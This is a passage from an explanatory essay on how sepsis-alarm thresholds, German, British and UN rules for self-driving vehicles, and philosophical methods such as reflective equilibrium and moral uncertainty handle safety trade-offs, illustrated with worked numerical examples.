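| Sepsis cases caught that had not received prompt antibiotics | 183 |

The model raised about seven false alarms for each case of sepsis it caught. Clinicians had already begun treating most of the patients it caught. An alarm is most useful before treatment begins, and the model raised 38 alarms for each patient it caught whom clinicians had not begun treating. When one patient with sepsis and one without were chosen at random, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

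Epic, the vendor, recommended an alarm threshold between 5 and 8, and the hospital chose 6. The hospital's leaders could weigh missed cases against their nurses' time, using the kind of loss ratio that determines any alarm threshold. But a hospital setting a threshold can choose only among the trade-offs its model makes possible. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused even more alarms, and the model was so weak that no threshold was good.

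Epic had made the more important decisions earlier, and most hospitals couldn't see them. Its developers had to define what counted as sepsis and when it began. They also let the model use clinicians' orders as evidence, including orders for antibiotics, which doctors usually place when they already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the illness, and found that the model then did no better than chance. Hospital committees had unknowingly agreed to buy an alarm that mostly confirmed what their doctors already thought.

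Epic replied to the 2021 study that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Epic has a point, because results depend on how a hospital uses the alarm. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. But Epic's reply makes the hospital responsible for finding out what the vendor's model does.

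Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off Epic's alarm rose from 9% to 21% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the threshold stayed the same while the patients changed, the balance between missed cases and false alarms that a hospital had accepted also changed, without anyone deciding on it.

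Epic released a replacement sepsis model in 2022 that uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and depends less on antibiotic orders. Epic advises hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local data should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also makes the model less consistent across hospitals.

Sepsis alarms meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions less well than either organ score does. The reasons for a threshold are usually relevant, since staff time is limited and false alarms wear people out. But hospitals seldom publish them, and a patient whose score stayed at 5 will probably never learn that there was a threshold, and so will be unable to appeal. Medical device regulators have not corrected this, because much of this software has reached hospitals without their review.

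There is more recent research on whether hospitals test their predictive models than on how they choose thresholds. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their patient record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that haven't checked accuracy can't know how many false alarms they are accepting for each case they catch, whoever chose the threshold. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have checked, so patients in poorer hospitals are more likely to depend on a threshold that nobody there has tested.

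## How have governments decided for self-driving vehicles?

Several governments have tried to agree on principles for self-driving vehicles before the vehicles become common, whereas hospitals mostly chose their alarm thresholds without public guidance. A government has a better claim to legitimacy than a carmaker, because pedestrians who never bought the car can still vote. But governments tend to write in general terms, and the car's software needs exact numbers.

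### Germany's ethics commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then Germany's transport minister, appointed a commission in July 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. One member was Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics in Munich. In *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), Lütge wrote that he knew of few if any earlier cases in which a broad committee of independent experts had written such a code before the regulations came.

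Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) met in full five times, heard outside experts, tried out experimental cars and published 20 rules in June 2017. Its fourteen members included a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, who chaired it, a serving member of Bavaria's constitutional court, an auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor, the president of the national automobile club, the head of the consumer organisations' federation and several professors. Nobody came from a group for pedestrians or cyclists. It is hard to call the commission independent, since a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development were also members.

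Under Rule 2, authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If they meet this criterion, some unavoidable risk is acceptable. The rule doesn't specify how much less harm is enough, or whether the comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. The commission knew that a car following this rule might cause an oil spill by hitting a road tanker to spare a pedestrian, or cut off a city's electricity by damaging property. It adopted the rule anyway because it expected the rule to reduce harm in most cases, and because no car could yet predict such knock-on effects. Few of the decisions in aviation or medicine come with such a clear account of the trade-offs the deciders knew they were making.

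The commission was more cautious about dilemmas in which somebody will die whatever the car does. Its example is a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. The commission concluded in Rule 8 that nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission thought programmers could not turn such a judgement, made in hindsight about one person's situation, into a general instruction.

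But the car on the hillside still has to do something. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge argued that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as possible. Braking is a reasonable default because it helps in almost every emergency, but it is also a programmed decision, and in this case the child bears the result. The commission gives a better answer in rule 5, where it asks designers to prevent dilemmas by making cars drive defensively and limiting where they operate. A car that takes a blind bend slowly may never face this dilemma, although its passengers will arrive later.

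### May a car count its victims?

Rule 9 is the most disputed. It bans any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". This seems to contradict the ban on offsetting, because software that reduces the number of people injured will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid three.

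Lütge's defence depends on the timing of the decision. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft, even to save more people on the ground. The passengers are particular people whom the state would be choosing to kill. A programmer who writes a general rule years in advance doesn't know who the victims will be, and may turn out to be one of them. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk, so even those it later harms had an interest in accepting it.

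The argument works only if the programming lowers everyone's risk, and the commission made this a condition. Suppose that in a city of a million people, ten emergencies a year occur in which a car can either go straight and kill three people or swerve and kill one. Swerving cuts the deaths from 30 a year to 10. The table compares two versions of this city. In one, anyone could be among the three or be the one. In the other, half the population only drives and half only walks, the three are always in cars, and the one is always on foot.

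| Who bears the risk | Yearly risk of death if cars go straight on | Yearly risk of death if cars swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody, if anyone could be in either position | 30 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Drivers, if the three are always in cars | 60 in a million | 0 |
| Walkers, if the one is always on foot | 0 | 20 in a million |

If residents could end up in either position, each has a selfish reason to agree in advance to swerving. The same rule saves as many lives when drivers and pedestrians are separate groups, but it moves risk onto people who get nothing in return. Rule 9 also covers this case, since its last sentence forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

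Real streets are somewhere between the two. Most people both walk and use cars, but children and many older people rarely or never drive. The commission required the programming to reduce risk to every road user "in equal measure", and hardly any setting could meet that requirement literally. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, for example, the planner that averaged the car's risk with everybody else's made other road users safer and the car's passengers less safe. A more workable reading is that nobody should be at greater risk than they would be among human drivers, though the commission did not put it that way.

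Lütge added that severity matters as well as numbers, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one. The commission as a whole did not reach that conclusion. It agreed that no one has a duty to die for others, and that it is wrong for a car to kill one person to save several. If several people are already in imminent danger, it thought that saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but it admitted that it had not fully agreed on this point and recommended further study.

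In Rule 12, the commission also called for programming guidance that is public, as transparent as possible, and reviewed by a suitable independent body. Lütge suggested a neutral organisation that would keep a catalogue of scenarios with agreed responses and test cars against it before they went on sale. His interviewer pointed out that competing manufacturers might otherwise choose different outcomes.

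In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, with a human supervisor who can switch them off remotely. The act requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must account for what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

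Parliament therefore adopted the parts of the code on which the commission had agreed. The act does not specify whether a car may steer towards one person to save three, and it omits the sentence protecting people who take no part in traffic. These omissions may have been wise, since a car will rarely face such a choice. But manufacturers must now either decide a question on which fourteen experts could not fully agree, or leave the outcome to the software's default behaviour.

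### Britain's choice between three standards

Britain concentrated on how safe a self-driving vehicle must be before it may go on the road. One can follow the decision through its published record, much of which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises. It began with a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law. They consulted on three possible standards:

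- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The standards differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. The average-driver standard measures total harm, so a fleet could meet it while making mistakes that no sober person would make, if it avoided enough other crashes. Suppose a fleet halves the number of deaths but sometimes fails to see people in yellow raincoats, like the vision system that Koopman's team tested. It would meet the average-driver standard, but anybody who watched it hit a plainly visible pedestrian would doubt that it was careful or competent. The no-fault standard would be the hardest of the three to meet, because it allows only crashes that other people cause.

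Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In their final report, in January 2022, the Law Commissions recommended that the law require the transport minister to publish a standard, instead of choosing one of the three options themselves. Legal expertise cannot determine how much risk the public should accept, and a minister has to answer to Parliament for the choice.

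The government of the day then proposed that self-driving vehicles be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made it the minimum. The act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Because the act also allows a higher standard, it left open for another two years the question of how safe the vehicles must be.

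The Department for Transport asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and published a summary of the answers in June 2026, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. These included eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. The department also held six workshops with members of the public, who expressed moderate support for the standard.

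The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at the floor, equivalent to careful and competent human drivers. It has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable
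8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

Most of these principles describe ordinary safe driving. The sixth is the closest to a rule about trade-offs. Under it, vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and everyone else, and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. It developed from a proposed fairness principle that 85% of those who answered the question about it had supported. It is looser than the German condition because it would allow some increase in one group's risk. Deciding how large an increase is disproportionate is itself a value trade-off, and the draft gives no guidance on it.

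### Is the British standard too low?

Several respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than a good human driver. They thought that asking only for equivalence would mean accepting the current number of deaths on British roads, when machines can see further and never get tired. The public may also forgive a machine less readily than a person. Some proposed a target such as ten times safer than human drivers.

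The department replied that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also argued that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules, slow approvals and so delay the safety benefits. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

The argument from delay is serious, but the department did not estimate how long the delay would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving vehicles would replace journeys that now kill 100 people a year. Vehicles that meet the lower standard would prevent 40 of those deaths a year starting now, while vehicles that meet a higher standard would prevent 80 a year starting in two years. After four years, either policy would have saved 160 lives. The lower standard would have saved more lives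 in total before that point, and the higher standard would have saved more after it.

This changes if the vehicles would have improved anyway. If, after three years, the early vehicles were preventing 80 deaths a year without any stricter rule, the lower standard would permanently keep its lead of 40 lives saved. So the disagreement depends largely on how long a higher standard would delay approval and whether developers would keep improving their vehicles without one, both of which people could estimate.

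Some of the department's own evidence weakens its case. It cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The department uses this to show that current vehicles can beat the average driver, but the same result suggests that a standard somewhat above careful and competent may be realistic. The department rightly warns that the results come from a single operator outside Britain. Still, it would need to show that British conditions or other companies' vehicles are very different before concluding that a higher standard would cause much delay.

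### Why the draft has no number

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as having a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or being as safe as the safest tenth of them. The department declined to set one because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Collision figures would also be available too late, since the minister has to authorise a vehicle before it has a record.

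A rough calculation supports the point about trial size, at least for deaths. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet with the same rate would average three deaths in 600 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer, a fleet would therefore need to drive about 600 million miles without a death. That would take 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, twelve years. The rate for deaths and serious injuries together is nearer 90 per billion miles, so the same fleet would need to drive about 33 million miles without either, which would take eight months. A numerical target for serious harm therefore seems possible within a few years of a large launch, though not before it.

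A harder problem is that there is no agreed crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody can simply subtract the careless ones. The department instead described the standard as a set of behaviours that examiners can check. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Such definitions are more useful to an engineer than the phrase "careful and competent" alone. But relying on them means assuming that a vehicle that drives well in a test will also crash less, which the department offers as its own view, without evidence.

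The draft also leaves out explainability, the ability to find out why a vehicle acted as it did. The department thinks other rules can deal with this better, as they can with cyber security. It names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security but names none for explainability, although respondents had listed transparent decision-making among the behaviours they wanted from a self-driving vehicle. The omission could matter more than any of the ten principles to a family trying to learn why a car did not brake.

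### What has happened since the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not seem to have published a response or final text. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft, and its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls the principles a strong and sensible foundation.

In London, the debate has shifted from how safe the vehicles must be to who may allow them to operate there. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) sets out criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' personal safety and taxi drivers' jobs. A vehicle could meet all ten national principles and still do badly on several of these criteria.

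The transport journalist Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, welcomed the committee's call for more local democratic accountability. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) complains that central government rather than Transport for London is setting the timetable. He also thinks there has been no informed national discussion of what driverless cars will mean. This second criticism is unfair on safety, where the discussion has lasted longer than most, but more plausible on jobs and traffic, which the safety principles do not cover.

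### A common standard from the United Nations

Countries should share a definition of careful driving because cars cross borders. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first worldwide regulations for automated driving systems, with support from the EU, the US, China, Japan, Britain and Canada, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

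The rules have two versions because countries approve cars differently. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as EU members and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US and Canada. It has no legal force in a country until that country's government writes it into law.

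The binding version is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

Both versions require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, the manufacturer must show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". A 2022 EU regulation, available on EUR-Lex, already uses much the same wording. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told delegates that the rules rely more on safety cases, company procedures and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to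 the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Some of the draft's requirements for driving were fairly definite. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and another that the system must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The second would have prohibited Uber's policy of slowing only gently once a crash was unavoidable. But the draft had no numerical performance requirements, and manufacturers would have to reduce severity without being told how to compare a pedestrian's broken leg with a passenger's whiplash.

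Britain noticed this gap and in May 2026 proposed guidance under which each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records the proposal. Manufacturers could choose different methods, such as comparing the vehicle with a mathematical model of a good driver or checking it against a list of behaviours. The wider guidance was still a draft when UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled it for review in September.

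Allowing several methods is sensible while nobody knows which is best, but it makes the standard less consistent than it looks, because two companies could meet the same requirement with quite different cars. Countries under the binding version recognise one another's approvals, so the more lenient reading could spread once one authority accepts it.

### Approval behind closed doors

A European dispute in 2026 shows how this can happen with a less advanced system. Tesla wanted approval for its hands-off driving software, which the driver must still supervise. EU law lets one country approve a new technology provisionally. A committee of national officials then votes on whether to extend the approval to the whole EU.

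On 30 April, the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels safety group, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could within weeks allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe, after approval by a single country. EU-wide approval still seems to have been pending in November, when Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) suggests that the new name and a revised UN rule on driver assistance could help the system win approval in both the EU and Britain.

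Making these decisions in private is harder to defend than leaving them to unelected officials. The officials represent elected governments, and few people would want a parliament to vote on each piece of driving software. But patients and doctors could challenge the US lung committee's reasons because it worked in the open, and a driver or cyclist who wants to know why officials accepted a certain level of risk needs the same openness. Commercial secrecy would justify withholding the software, but not the officials' reasons.

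### Should the authority that permits a risk pay for it?

The German commission expected accountability to shift from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the policy and legal decisions. Keiichi Ito, of the US Attorney's Office, would place much more of that accountability on the public bodies. The abstract of his paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

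Ito starts from a German legal doctrine called permitted risk. Society lets people drive, knowing that some will die, because everyone benefits from cars. But when someone dies, it looks for an individual driver to hold legally responsible. Ito considers this lopsided, and thinks it becomes untenable once no driver is making decisions. He proposes that the authorities that approve and supervise the vehicles be liable for accidents. Manufacturers would contribute the money through a scheme modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

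This would help with the problem of many hands, because an injured person would not have to work out whether the fault lay with the sensor maker, the programmer or the fleet operator. An authority that expects to pay also has a reason to ask what threshold the manufacturer chose, a question the FAA did not ask in time about MCAS.

But Ito's proposal could create bad incentives for both the authority and manufacturers. Suppose an authority approves a fleet that kills 10 people a year and prevents 40 deaths that human drivers would have caused. It would pay compensation for the 10 deaths but get no credit for preventing the 40, because nobody can identify the people who were saved. It might then reject vehicles that save lives, causing the delay that worries the British government. Manufacturers would have less reason to be careful if they all paid the same amount. A fund could solve much of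 this second problem by charging companies more if their vehicles crash more often, as motor insurers do, but the authority would still get no credit for the deaths it prevents. The proposal is strongest as a way to compensate victims. To improve decisions about risk, it would need a way to count the deaths that an approval prevents.

### What is left for the engineer?

Under all of these rules, an engineer still has to decide how likely a collision must be before the car brakes hard. In this invented example, a fleet drives the same number of miles each year at one of three thresholds. A lower threshold protects more pedestrians but causes more needless stops, which can lead to rear-end collisions. Careful and competent human drivers would injure 20 people over the same distance.

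| Threshold for hard braking | Pedestrians injured | People injured in rear-end crashes | Total injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| 1% | 4 | 60 | 64 |

The careful and competent standard rules out the 1% threshold, which would injure three times as many people as good human drivers would. This is useful because a company that feared headlines about dead pedestrians might have chosen 1%. Both other thresholds pass, since 20 injuries equals the human figure.

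Choosing 5% over 20% would spare six pedestrians but injure ten more people in rear-end crashes. The principles support different choices. A rule to reduce the number of people injured favours 20%, and the UN requirement not to cause collisions arguably does too. Lütge's point about severity probably favours 5%, because a car does more damage to a pedestrian than to somebody wearing a seat belt. The German rule against sacrificing people who take no part in traffic probably favours 5% as well. The British principle against a disproportionate increase in risk could support either, depending on which group's risk is considered.

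Prohibitions leave fewer decisions open than aims do. An engineer can obey the German ban on weighing people by age or sex by leaving those features out of the cost function, and an inspector can check that they are absent. But the ban covers only the weights that somebody programmed, so a car with no age variable could still hit more children if its sensors are worse at detecting them. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried that sensors may be worse at detecting children, because they are short, and wheelchair users, because they move differently.

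General principles therefore narrow the engineer's choice, sometimes by a lot, but still leave the company to decide within a range. Under the guidance that Britain proposed at the UN, the company would have to explain to the authority that approves the car how it interprets the standard, but none of the ten British principles would require it to tell the pedestrians.

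## Can a philosophical procedure settle the trade-off?

Public principles leave a carmaker with a range of acceptable settings, and somebody still has to pick one. Philosophers have developed several procedures for reaching a moral answer when people disagree, and a company or committee could try using one to choose. The simplest is to apply a single moral theory. Another is to adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. A third is to weigh different moral theories by how likely each is to be right.

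### Applying one moral theory

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, asks whether self-driving cars should make unprotected left turns. In countries that drive on the right, these turns cross oncoming traffic with no signal to stop it. A car can avoid the turn by driving around the block, which is safer but slower. The risk of any one turn is negligible, but across a large fleet it adds up to a significant number of expected injuries.

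Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences and aims for the greatest total happiness. Himmelreich thinks a utilitarian would probably allow the turns, assuming that arriving sooner creates more happiness than driving around the block. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet faces 60 million such turns a year, that each detour takes an extra minute, and that turning causes one more death a year than the detours would. The detours would take a million hours of passengers' time, or about 114 years. If the person who dies would have lived another 40 years, turning left is better only if an hour wasted in a car is more than about 35% as bad as an hour of life lost. Two utilitarians who put that figure at 10% and 50% would therefore disagree about whether to allow the turns.

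The theory doesn't supply that percentage. Dignum (2017) argues more generally in *Responsible Autonomy* that anyone who aims at the best for the most people must first decide what counts as best, which could be health, wealth or something else.

A rights-based theory judges actions by what people owe each other. It would probably start with the oncoming driver, who bears part of the risk and gains nothing from the passenger's saved minute. If that driver has a right not to be endangered for somebody else's convenience, the car should go around the block. But a strict version of this right would forbid almost all driving, because every trip puts somebody at some risk. The theory needs an exception, perhaps for very small risks, or for risks that people impose on each other and all benefit from. The second exception covers left turns fairly well, since the oncoming driver will want to turn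 left on another day. It doesn't cover driving through a school zone to avoid a detour, another of Himmelreich's examples, because the children get no share of the time saved.

The theories rule some things out, and they direct attention to different facts. But a designer who adopts either one still has to choose a number for how bad a wasted hour is or how small a risk must be to need no justification.

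The designer also has to choose the theory. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) use the term "first-order moral approach" for the idea that political philosophy should find the correct moral theory and apply it. Philosophers disagree about which theory that is, so a carmaker that programmed its favourite would impose it on many people who have good reasons to reject it.

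### Adjusting principles to fit cases

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method in which people work back and forth between their judgements about cases and the principles that might explain them, revising either until the two are consistent. No one has to pick a theory at the start. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

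Rawls wanted to begin with considered judgements, which people make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. Engineers whose bonuses depend on the launch date would not meet the last condition. Any judgement can be revised, however confident people are in it.

Suppose a design team uses the method to choose when a car should brake hard. In the invented fleet from the discussion of government standards, braking at a 20% chance of a collision leaves 12 pedestrians and 4 people in rear-end crashes injured each year. Braking at 5% leaves 6 pedestrians and 14 people in rear-end crashes injured. The team might go through these steps:

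1. It collects its judgements. Members are sure that a pedestrian's broken leg is worse than a driver's stiff neck, and some think a car should always brake hard if there is any chance that a child is ahead.
2. It proposes a principle, which is to injure as few people as possible. This favours 20%, with 16 injuries against 20.
3. It compares the principle with its judgements and finds a conflict, because the principle counts a broken leg and a stiff neck equally.
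4. It revises the principle to weigh injuries by severity. After looking at hospital records, members judge the average pedestrian injury to be 1.5 times as bad as the average rear-end injury. The 20% threshold still wins, but only by 22 to 23.
5. It tests the new principle on further cases. Members notice that the car behind may also have a child in it, and they give up the judgement that a car should always brake hard for a child.

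If the team stopped here, it would have what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium, which mostly makes people's existing opinions more consistent. To reach a wide equilibrium, it would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields.

Suppose a second team follows the same steps with the same data, but one of its firmest judgements is that people who gain nothing from a journey should not bear its risks. It therefore raises the weight on pedestrians from 1.5 to 3.

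| Threshold for hard braking | Total harm if all injuries count equally | Total harm in the first team's view (pedestrian injuries count 1.5) | Total harm in the second team's view (pedestrian injuries count 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 22 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 23 | 32 |

The first team chooses 20% and the second chooses 5%, although neither has made a mistake. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium. In his early work he seems to have hoped that everyone's equilibria would converge, but he later came to think that free people who reason well will still disagree, because moral questions are complex and people's experience differs.

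The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two equilibria conflict, each side should trace where they diverged and ask which of them made the better decision at that point. This would help the two teams a great deal, because they agree about the crashes and how bad the injuries are, and need only discuss whether pedestrians deserve extra weight for gaining nothing from the trip. They don't have to agree on an exact figure, since any total weight above about 1.67 favours the 5% threshold. If both still think their own choice reasonable after that discussion, the method can't help them further.

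The method can also overturn a confident judgement. Norman Daniels, who helped devise the conditions for fair rationing in health care, gives an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people initially believe that rationing treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. But since everyone ages, while hardly anyone changes race, a rule that treated the young and the old differently throughout everybody's life need not leave one person worse off than another. Some age rationing might therefore be acceptable. This argument is weaker for a new rule, such as extra points for children in organ allocation, because patients who are already old did not benefit from it when they were young.

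Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is nearly empty, since it permits almost any argument and doesn't specify which belief to give up. Its results can also depend on how problems are presented. In one experiment, the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. A committee that considers the injured pedestrian first might therefore choose a different threshold from one that starts with the rear-end crash. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) notes that hardly anyone had tried to state the method formally, and proposes a formal model.

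Even so, engineers and doctors already do something similar, though they don't usually call it by that name. The ACAS X team changed its penalties after seeing the system reverse its advice ten times in one encounter, and doctors questioned the UK liver score after noticing which patients it passed over. Both groups judged particular cases and found a fault in a formula that had looked reasonable.

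### Weighing the theories by probability

A team that cannot settle on one set of principles still has to decide whether to ship a car. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people who must act while unsure which moral theory is right should treat this uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts.

A person's credence in a theory is how probable they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. The decision-maker calculates

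expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in each theory × choiceworthiness under that theory)

and picks the option with the highest total. The hospital alarm used the same sort of calculation, with possible diagnoses in place of moral theories.

In this invented example, theory A is a form of utilitarianism that favours left turns, and theory B is a rights-based theory that favours driving around the block. The designers have a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

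| Option | Score under theory A | Score under theory B | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: turn left | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Y: drive around the block | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

Y has the higher expected score, even though the designers think A is more likely to be right, because choosing Y loses 4 points if A is right, while choosing X loses 8 if B is right. If c is the credence in A, the options tie when 10c = 6c + 8(1 − c), which gives c = 2/3, and X has the higher expected score when c is above that.

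MacAskill and colleagues object to the simpler rule of following whichever theory seems most probable, because it ignores the stakes and its answer depends on how people happen to count theories. Suppose the designers learn that A comes in two slightly different versions, both favouring left turns, and give each a credence of 0.3. B would then be their most probable theory, so they would have to switch to driving around the block, even though they had learned nothing relevant to left turns.

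The case for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike is also fairly strong. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding whether to eat chicken.

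### Who sets the credences and the scale?

In the left-turn example, somebody had to decide that A deserved a credence of 0.6. A credence of 0.7 would have reversed the result. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that people should have some doubt about their moral views, but otherwise sets aside the question of what credences they should have. It also discusses a single decision-maker, whereas a car's designers, its passengers and the oncoming driver may have different credences.

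Somebody also had to put the two theories on a common scale. If one point under B were worth half as much, its scores would be 0 and 4, and X would win 6 to 5.2. It is hard to say what would make one scale correct, because the theories differ on what matters.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that such comparisons often make sense, and that where they don't, theories can still be put on the same scale in a principled way. Their method adjusts each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. This is meant to give the theories equal influence before they are weighted by credence.

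In the example, equalising the variance reverses the result. With only two options, the gap between X and Y becomes the same size under both theories, so the choice follows the more probable theory and the cars turn left. But suppose the designers add a third option, Z, which is to keep the cars in the garage. Theory A gives it 0 and theory B gives it 8. Nobody would choose Z, because it is worse than Y under A and no better under B. But its low score under A increases the spread of A's scores, so after the adjustment the gap between X and Y counts for less under A than under B, and Y beats X. A designer could change the decision about left turns by adding or removing an option that nobody would choose.

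A designer could avoid this by adjusting the scores over every option a car might ever face, but someone would have to write that very long list.

MacAskill and colleagues say that their approach would also work with imprecise credences. In the original example, designers would need to settle a disagreement about their credence in A only if some put it above two thirds and others below. If their credences ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, they would all choose Y.

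Another worry is that the method makes people obey a demanding theory even if they have only a small credence in it. Peter Singer, for example, has argued that people in rich countries who don't give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. In reply, MacAskill and colleagues roughly estimate that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone with less than 1% may keep the money. They write that applying the method to such a case "requires doing first-order moral philosophy". This is a good defence of the method, but it means that a carmaker has to argue about the theories before it can do the calculation.

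The reply works less well against theories with enormous stakes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars prevents 100 human deaths a year but kills a billion insects. Even if we give the theory only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the expected loss is equivalent to 1,000 human deaths, so the cars should not be used.

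### A parliament of moral theories

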